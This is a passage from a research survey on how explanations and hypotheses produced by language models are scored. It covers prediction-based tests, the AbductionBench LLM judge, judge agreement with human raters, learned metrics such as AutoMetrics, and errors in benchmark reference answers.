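| True mechanism in words | 87.6 | 82.9 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
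| Hypothesis by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Hypothesis by Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| Mismatched text | 38.1 | 39.9 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| No text | 16.7 | 16.8 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

A correct description in words loses 12 to 17 points, either because the words leave some consequences unspecified or because the model reading them makes mistakes. An agent that found the true mechanism and described it well would therefore still score only about 85%. This loss measures the difficulty that He and colleagues expected with ordinary language.

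On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower MCA than the mismatched text but a better MCNLL, so its hypotheses led to fewer confident mistakes. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's MCNLL of 1.39 is worse than the 1.10 from giving each answer a probability of one third. Some of the agents' losses have nothing to do with the quality of their hypotheses, because Xie and colleagues scored missing or invalid outputs as if the agent had written nothing. This affected 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup.

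One mechanism generates the hidden outcomes, so a different hypothesis can fail even if it fits the agent's data, as in GEAR's simulation. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) also tests proposals on data from simulated interventions, and accepts errors of up to 10% in effect size.

Outside simulations, researchers can test hypotheses on real data that the system has not seen. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a language model picks the three written hypotheses most relevant to a new case and predicts the outcome from them. The score is the model's accuracy, including on data of a different kind from the training data. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), a model follows a written explanation to predict another model's outputs, but the predicting model's prompt also contains training data.

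### Checking that the explanation helped

A model may predict well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested this with short descriptions of what a feature inside a neural network responds to. A small model learned to predict from each description which words would activate the feature, and it scored 0.526. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of that, so most of the first score came from clues in the test data.

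*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three forecasts of the same experiment. The first uses only a description of the experiment, the second adds the explanation written for it, and the third instead adds an explanation written for a different experiment. If $R_D$, $R_M$ and $R_S$ are the average errors of these forecasts, the explanation earns credit when both $R_D - R_M$ and $R_S - R_M$ are positive. The second difference tests whether the explanation's content matters or any similar text would do.

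Each experiment changed a machine-learning system, and language models wrote the explanations and forecasts. Across 72 experiments on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, the average forecast error was 0.02056 with the description alone, 0.02041 with the matching explanation and 0.02023 with an explanation from another experiment. With a smaller forecasting model, the matching explanation raised the error from 0.01823 to 0.02020.

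The explanations made the forecasts more stable. When the larger model made the same forecast twice, its answers differed 64.5% less with the matching explanation and 59.1% less with the borrowed one. An evaluator who took agreement between repeated answers as a sign of quality would have judged both explanations helpful, although neither clearly improved accuracy.

Explanations can help in this test. When Ning and colleagues wrote an explanation themselves, using a mechanism they knew to be correct, the forecasting error was 2.6 percentage points lower than with the description alone.

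## Asking a language model to judge: AbductionBench

The quickest way to score an explanation is to have a language model read it and decide whether it is correct. Running a hypothesis as a program, or testing its forecasts, takes far more work. *AbductionBench*, which a team from three universities in Tehran released in November 2026, grades most of its written answers with a language model.

### 27 datasets and one judge

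AbductionBench combines 27 existing datasets in which a system has to explain things such as everyday stories, medical cases, scientific findings, computer failures and cyberattacks. It tests eight language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In 21 of the datasets, the model gets all the evidence at the start. In five, it has to ask for evidence, for example by questioning a simulated patient, and in one it receives the evidence in stages. Each dataset contributes 50 questions. On the 21 datasets that give all the evidence at the start, every model answered each question three times directly and three times after reasoning step by step.

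AbductionBench separates two tasks, generating an explanation and selecting one from a list. It follows the survey by Salimi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the benchmark, in making this distinction. Peirce described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one, and researchers still use the word for either task.

Answers selected from given options need no judge. Two logic datasets require written answers to match the reference exactly. For nearly all other written answers, the judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scores each answer 1 or 0 against the reference. It is instructed to ignore differences in wording and level of detail if both texts identify the same cause. An answer gets 0 if it names a different cause, hedges without committing to any cause, or adds a mechanism that contradicts the reference.

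### What the judge repairs

In one of the datasets, AthenaBench, the task is to identify the hacker group behind a series of attacks. Hacker groups often have several names. Sednit, for example, is also called APT28. If the reference is "APT28" and a model answers "Sednit", exact matching, BLEU and ROUGE all give the answer zero. METEOR does too, unless its lexicon lists the two names as synonyms. A language model used as a judge can accept the answer if it has learned that both names refer to the same group.

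Aliases can't fully solve this problem because nobody can list every way to phrase a sentence-long explanation. Under AbductionBench's instructions, the judge should also accept "There was heavy rain in the night" when the reference is "It rained overnight", and reject "It never rained overnight". The surface-matching metrics got both wrong.

Even with this more forgiving comparison, the best model named the right group in only 44% of the AthenaBench cases. In 78.5% of the runs, the model gave the same name after every installment of evidence. Each case has one responsible group, so most of the low scores probably reflect wrong answers.

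The judge still rejects plausible explanations that differ from the reference. If the reference is "It rained overnight", "The sprinkler was left on" gets 0 because it names a different cause. The judge's prompt has a slot for the observations, so the judge may well detect that a sprinkler would explain the wet grass, but its instructions don't allow it to give credit for that. "Either it rained or the sprinkler ran" would also fail, for hedging, although it is the most accurate summary of the evidence.

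### Choosing an explanation and writing one

AbductionBench uses ART in both formats, so the same model can be scored on choosing an explanation and on writing one. ART offers two options, so random guessing is right half the time. The third column corrects for this by converting an accuracy of $p$ to $2p - 1$, which assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it can't identify the right explanation.

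| Model on ART | Chose the right explanation (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Judge accepted its own explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B, step by step | 92.0 | 84 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, step by step | 88.0 | 76 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, direct answer | 70.0 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Average over all models | 84.5 | 69 | 38.2 |

Guessing explains part of the gap, but about 31 points remain for Qwen-3.5-27B. With 50 stories, the margin of error on its 52.7% is about 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On e-CARE, the average falls from 82.8% for choosing to 47.5% for writing. (Qwen's scores cover only the answers it completed, because it often failed to follow the format when it reasoned step by step.)

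One interpretation, which AbductionBench adopts, is that models are worse at thinking of explanations than at recognizing them. This is plausible, since the list of options already gives the model candidate explanations. One system in the benchmark, Jev, cannot write explanations. It only returns a choice and a probability for each option, and it chose correctly on 86.7% of the ART questions.

The other reading is that models wrote many good explanations that differed from the reference. On the same dataset, Zhao and colleagues' raters found almost nothing wrong with explanations by the 2023 version of GPT-4. The raters' criteria were fairly lenient, but it is hard to believe that a strong 2026 model fails to explain almost half of these short stories.

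The scores on UNcommonsense also fit the second reading better. The judge accepted 60.7% of explanations on UNcommonsense, where outcomes are deliberately unlikely, and 38.2% on ART, where endings are mostly ordinary. If the scores measured only the ability to explain, the ordinary stories should be easier. Perhaps an unlikely outcome has fewer good explanations, so more answers match the reference. However, the judge's prompt can include extra criteria for particular datasets, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

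People could distinguish between the two readings by rating whether the rejected explanations are valid, seeing the two observations but not the reference. The judge accepts about 53 of every 100 explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B and rejects the other 47. If people found 40 of those 47 valid, about 93 of the 100 would be good, and the gap would come almost entirely from the scoring. If they found only five valid, about 58 would be good, and the model really would be much worse at writing explanations than at choosing them.

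An easier test would reuse ART's human-written explanations, since many stories have several. A researcher could give the judge one worker's explanation as the answer and another's as the reference. People accepted 96% of the human explanations in Bhagavatula and colleagues' ratings, so if the judge accepted only 60%, most of the shortfall would come from the comparison with a single reference. A model's score of 52.7% would then be close to a person's score.

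AbductionBench reports neither test. The team read random samples of the judge's verdicts and revised the prompts, but acknowledge that they did not evaluate the judge systematically or report full figures for its agreement with people.

The selection format can also reject valid answers. In one version, models may pick more than one explanation, and they get credit only if their choices match the official set exactly. The average score on ART then falls from 84.5% to 75.0%. Some of the extra choices may be mistakes, but ART has only one official answer per question, and crowd workers found that about a fifth of its "wrong" explanations also made sense.

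### The reference also affects the scores for reasoning

The same judge model scores the steps of each chain of reasoning. A step counts as helpful if it moves toward the correct answer and harmful if it makes a false or misleading claim that leads away from it. The judge sees the correct answer and is told to use hindsight. If a model concludes that the sprinkler was the cause and the correct answer is rain, its sensible steps could therefore count as harmful.

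In three models' correct chains, 72% of steps were helpful, compared with 19% in their incorrect ones. AbductionBench points out that this difference partly restates whether the answer was correct. Runs also ended correctly 39.7% of the time when the model's first question was relevant and 16.6% of the time otherwise, but the judge decided relevance by looking at the correct answer, so this finding has the same problem.

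Step scores can still show flaws in reasoning that an answer score misses. In one murder mystery, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right killer, but the judge marked four of its six steps as harmful. The last step discussed only the other suspect, so the reasoning did not lead to the answer.

### How often judges agree with people

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested judges on paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions. The English questions came from a Reddit forum and the Chinese ones from exams. For each of 7,323 pairs of answers, two people read a reference, noted its key points and decided which answer covered them better or whether the two tied. The kappa for agreement between the two people was about 0.65. The table gives the average accuracy on the English and Chinese parts.

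| Method | Agreement with the human verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| Three other people with doctorates | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 |
| ROUGE | 52.6 |
| Preferring the longer answer | 47.7 |

GPT-5 is nine points better than BERTScore but 17 points worse than people. The judges were particularly bad at recognizing ties. When people called a pair equal, the best judge, GPT-4o, agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. This would matter for abduction, where two explanations are often about equally good.

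Judges also disagreed with one another. On the English questions, o1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B were each right about 63% of the time, yet the kappa between them was only 0.06. A system could therefore win with one judge and lose with another that was equally accurate overall. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered as well. When Fan and colleagues set it to zero, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in English fell from 59.6% to 2.7%. That is far below guessing, so the model probably often failed to return a usable verdict.

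These judges are one to two years old, and newer ones may do better. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts on research ideas about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Even with better judges, *LFQA-E* would still measure agreement about which answer is closer to a reference. The human raters also worked from the reference, so neither they nor the judges would give much credit to a good point missing from it.

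*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with human ratings of correctness and informativeness on three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, ANTIQUE has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, and WikiEval has factual questions about Wikipedia pages. Seven language models wrote the answers. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the seven models.

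| Method | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 with general instructions | – | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 with detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

(The published "average" rows differ from the means of the seven figures above them. For GPT-4 with detailed instructions on ANTIQUE, the published average is 0.85, which is higher than any of the seven.)

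The judge's advantage depends on how open the question is. On WikiEval, where a question usually has one factual answer, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did slightly better than GPT-4. On ANTIQUE, where reasonable answers can differ widely, both metrics were almost useless and GPT-4 did well. Explanations in ART are more like ANTIQUE's answers than WikiEval's.

### Learning the criteria from human ratings

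The criteria in a judge's prompt may not be the ones people care about. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from fewer than 100 human ratings for the task. A language model reads the task description and the ratings and proposes 17 judges, most of which use a single criterion or a rubric (a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score). A search step then picks the most relevant metrics from these judges and 48 existing metrics, including the surface-matching ones.

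A regression combines them, much as in IBE-Eval, but it learns from human ratings instead of correct answers. If $X$ holds the standardized scores of every metric on every output and $y$ holds the ratings, the method looks for the weights $w$ whose weighted total varies most closely with the ratings:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2$$

The method keeps the metrics with the largest weights and repeats the calculation with only those. It suits this problem because there may be nearly as many metrics as ratings, and the metrics often overlap.

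Ryan and colleagues compared the result with a judge given the original instructions for human raters. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation with human ratings when the language model is Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Best existing metric | LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpful chat replies | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
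| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.272 means that the judge orders two outputs the same way people do about 64% of the time. Its correlation of 0.025 on code suggestions corresponds to 51%, which is about the same as guessing. Learned criteria helped on every task with this model, but the judge's results on product descriptions and travel plans varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper reports a gain of 33.4% on product descriptions, but the figures in its table imply about 40%. With GPT-4o-mini, the method failed on travel plans, where its correlation was −0.034.

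None of the five tasks tests reasoning, so these figures only suggest what to expect from judges of explanations. The approach could also work for explanations. People could rate about 80 of them for validity, and the regression would find the criteria that predict their ratings.

Ryan and colleagues also tested how their metrics react to edited outputs. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which a deliberately worsened output gets a lower score than the original. Stability measures how little the score changes when the wording changes but the quality does not:

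$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s^{(i)}_{\text{worse}} < s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}\bigr], \qquad \text{Stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}-s^{(i)}_{\text{same}}\bigr|$$

Both checks are useful for a judge of explanations, but they would not reveal the weakness of AbductionBench's judge. That judge should lower the score when "It rained overnight" becomes "It never rained overnight", and keep the score when it becomes "There was heavy rain in the night". It could therefore pass both tests and still reject the sprinkler explanation. A third test would replace the answer with a different valid one and check that the score stays high.

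### Three ways to instruct a judge

A researcher can tell a judge to check whether an answer matches a reference, apply a rubric, or rate validity from the evidence alone. The table shows what a careful judge should decide about the wet grass under each instruction if the reference is "It rained overnight".

| Instruction | "There was heavy rain in the night" | "The sprinkler was left on" | "Aliens watered the lawn" | Main risk |
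|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reference | Accept | Reject | Reject | Rejects valid alternatives and repeats mistakes in the reference |
| Apply a rubric | Accept | Accept, if the rubric does not require rain | Reject, if the rubric requires a likely cause | Leaves out something important or demands too much |
| Rate validity from the evidence | Accept | Accept | Reject, if the judge considers how likely the cause is | Accepts whatever sounds plausible |

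Comparing answers with a reference works well for questions with one correct answer, such as who carried out an attack. The judge only has to recognize whether two texts mean the same thing, which is easier than working out the answer. Abduction and induction can have several good answers, so the score will be too low by an unknown amount.

A rubric makes the standard explicit. DEERLET's four criteria are a rubric that a person applied, and none of them refers to the reference rule. In Xian and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's with detailed instructions than with general ones for all seven answering models on ANTIQUE, but for only three of the seven on WikiEval.

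Writing a good rubric is difficult even for experts. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents on complete physics research projects and grades their work with rubrics. It also checks the rubrics by applying them to the human-written papers and reports behind the tasks. Most scored 100%, but at least two failed a blocking criterion. For a project on glass, the original research paper scored 50% and a report written to accompany the task scored about 92%. A sound paper may not cover everything a rubric asks for, so a low score may reflect a mismatch with the rubric more than the quality of the science.

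Rating validity from the evidence is the only one of the three instructions that allows full credit for any good explanation, whatever the reference or rubric contains. It is also the hardest for the judge, which needs enough background knowledge about lawns, sprinklers and weather to tell a likely cause from an unlikely one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that, without a reference, judges scoring answers to questions about images accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation comes with them. In abduction, the explanation is the answer, so a judge may have trouble telling one that merely sounds right from one that fits the evidence.

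SocREval compromises by having the judge write its own answer first, but that answer then acts as a reference. Another compromise is to show the judge a human reference as one example of an acceptable answer and let it accept others, as some graders of mathematical proofs do. The judge could then use the information in the reference without requiring answers to match it.

### When the reference is wrong

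A reference can also be false. This matters most when a program checks only the final answer, as in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The program will then mark a correct answer wrong. In First Proof, a similar challenge in mathematics, people assess the proofs. A person who reads the reasoning may notice that the reference is mistaken.

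In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. They attributed each one to an error by the model, a grader that failed to recognize a correct answer, or a faulty question or reference answer. On the three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, the model was wrong in only four of the 152 cases checked.

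Some of the grader's errors were the wording problem in mathematical form. In one question, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth, of equal weight $P$, rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in the rope as the expression on the left, and the reference was the expression on the right:

$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{18}$$

The two formulas are equal, but the grader compares their structure and gave the answer zero. Errors of this kind were the most common on the two benchmarks that grade by fixed rules. On the third, UGPhysics, whose grader includes an LLM judge, only three of 22 cases were grader errors and 18 came from faulty questions or references. A judge that recognizes equivalent answers still depends on the reference being correct.

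CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, provides the clearest evidence of how much flawed questions and references can affect scores. Physicists repaired 29 questions or references and removed one question. With the same LLM judge before and after, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this rise is harder to interpret. The corrected set has only 116 of the original 202 questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86 of the removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They had good reason to remove the faulty ones, but any faulty question on which the model got credit for a wrong answer stayed in.

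Checking every reference takes a lot of work, so researchers look for shortcuts. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, looked for questions on which two models gave the same answer, one that disagreed with the reference. It found 168 such answers and checked 157 by deriving the solution again. Only six references were wrong. Both models belong to the Qwen family, which may be why they so often made the same mistake.

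The number is also small because the models are strong. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's references are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, only about 6% of the answers that the benchmark rejects are actually correct. If it gets 2% wrong, about two thirds of the rejected answers are correct. Reference errors that hardly matter for a weak model can therefore account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

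A new derivation can settle whether the model or the reference is right in physics, but not for questions such as why the grass was wet or why Sadie reached the peak of her hike. To find the doubtful references in ART, Nie and colleagues had to ask 100 people about each question.
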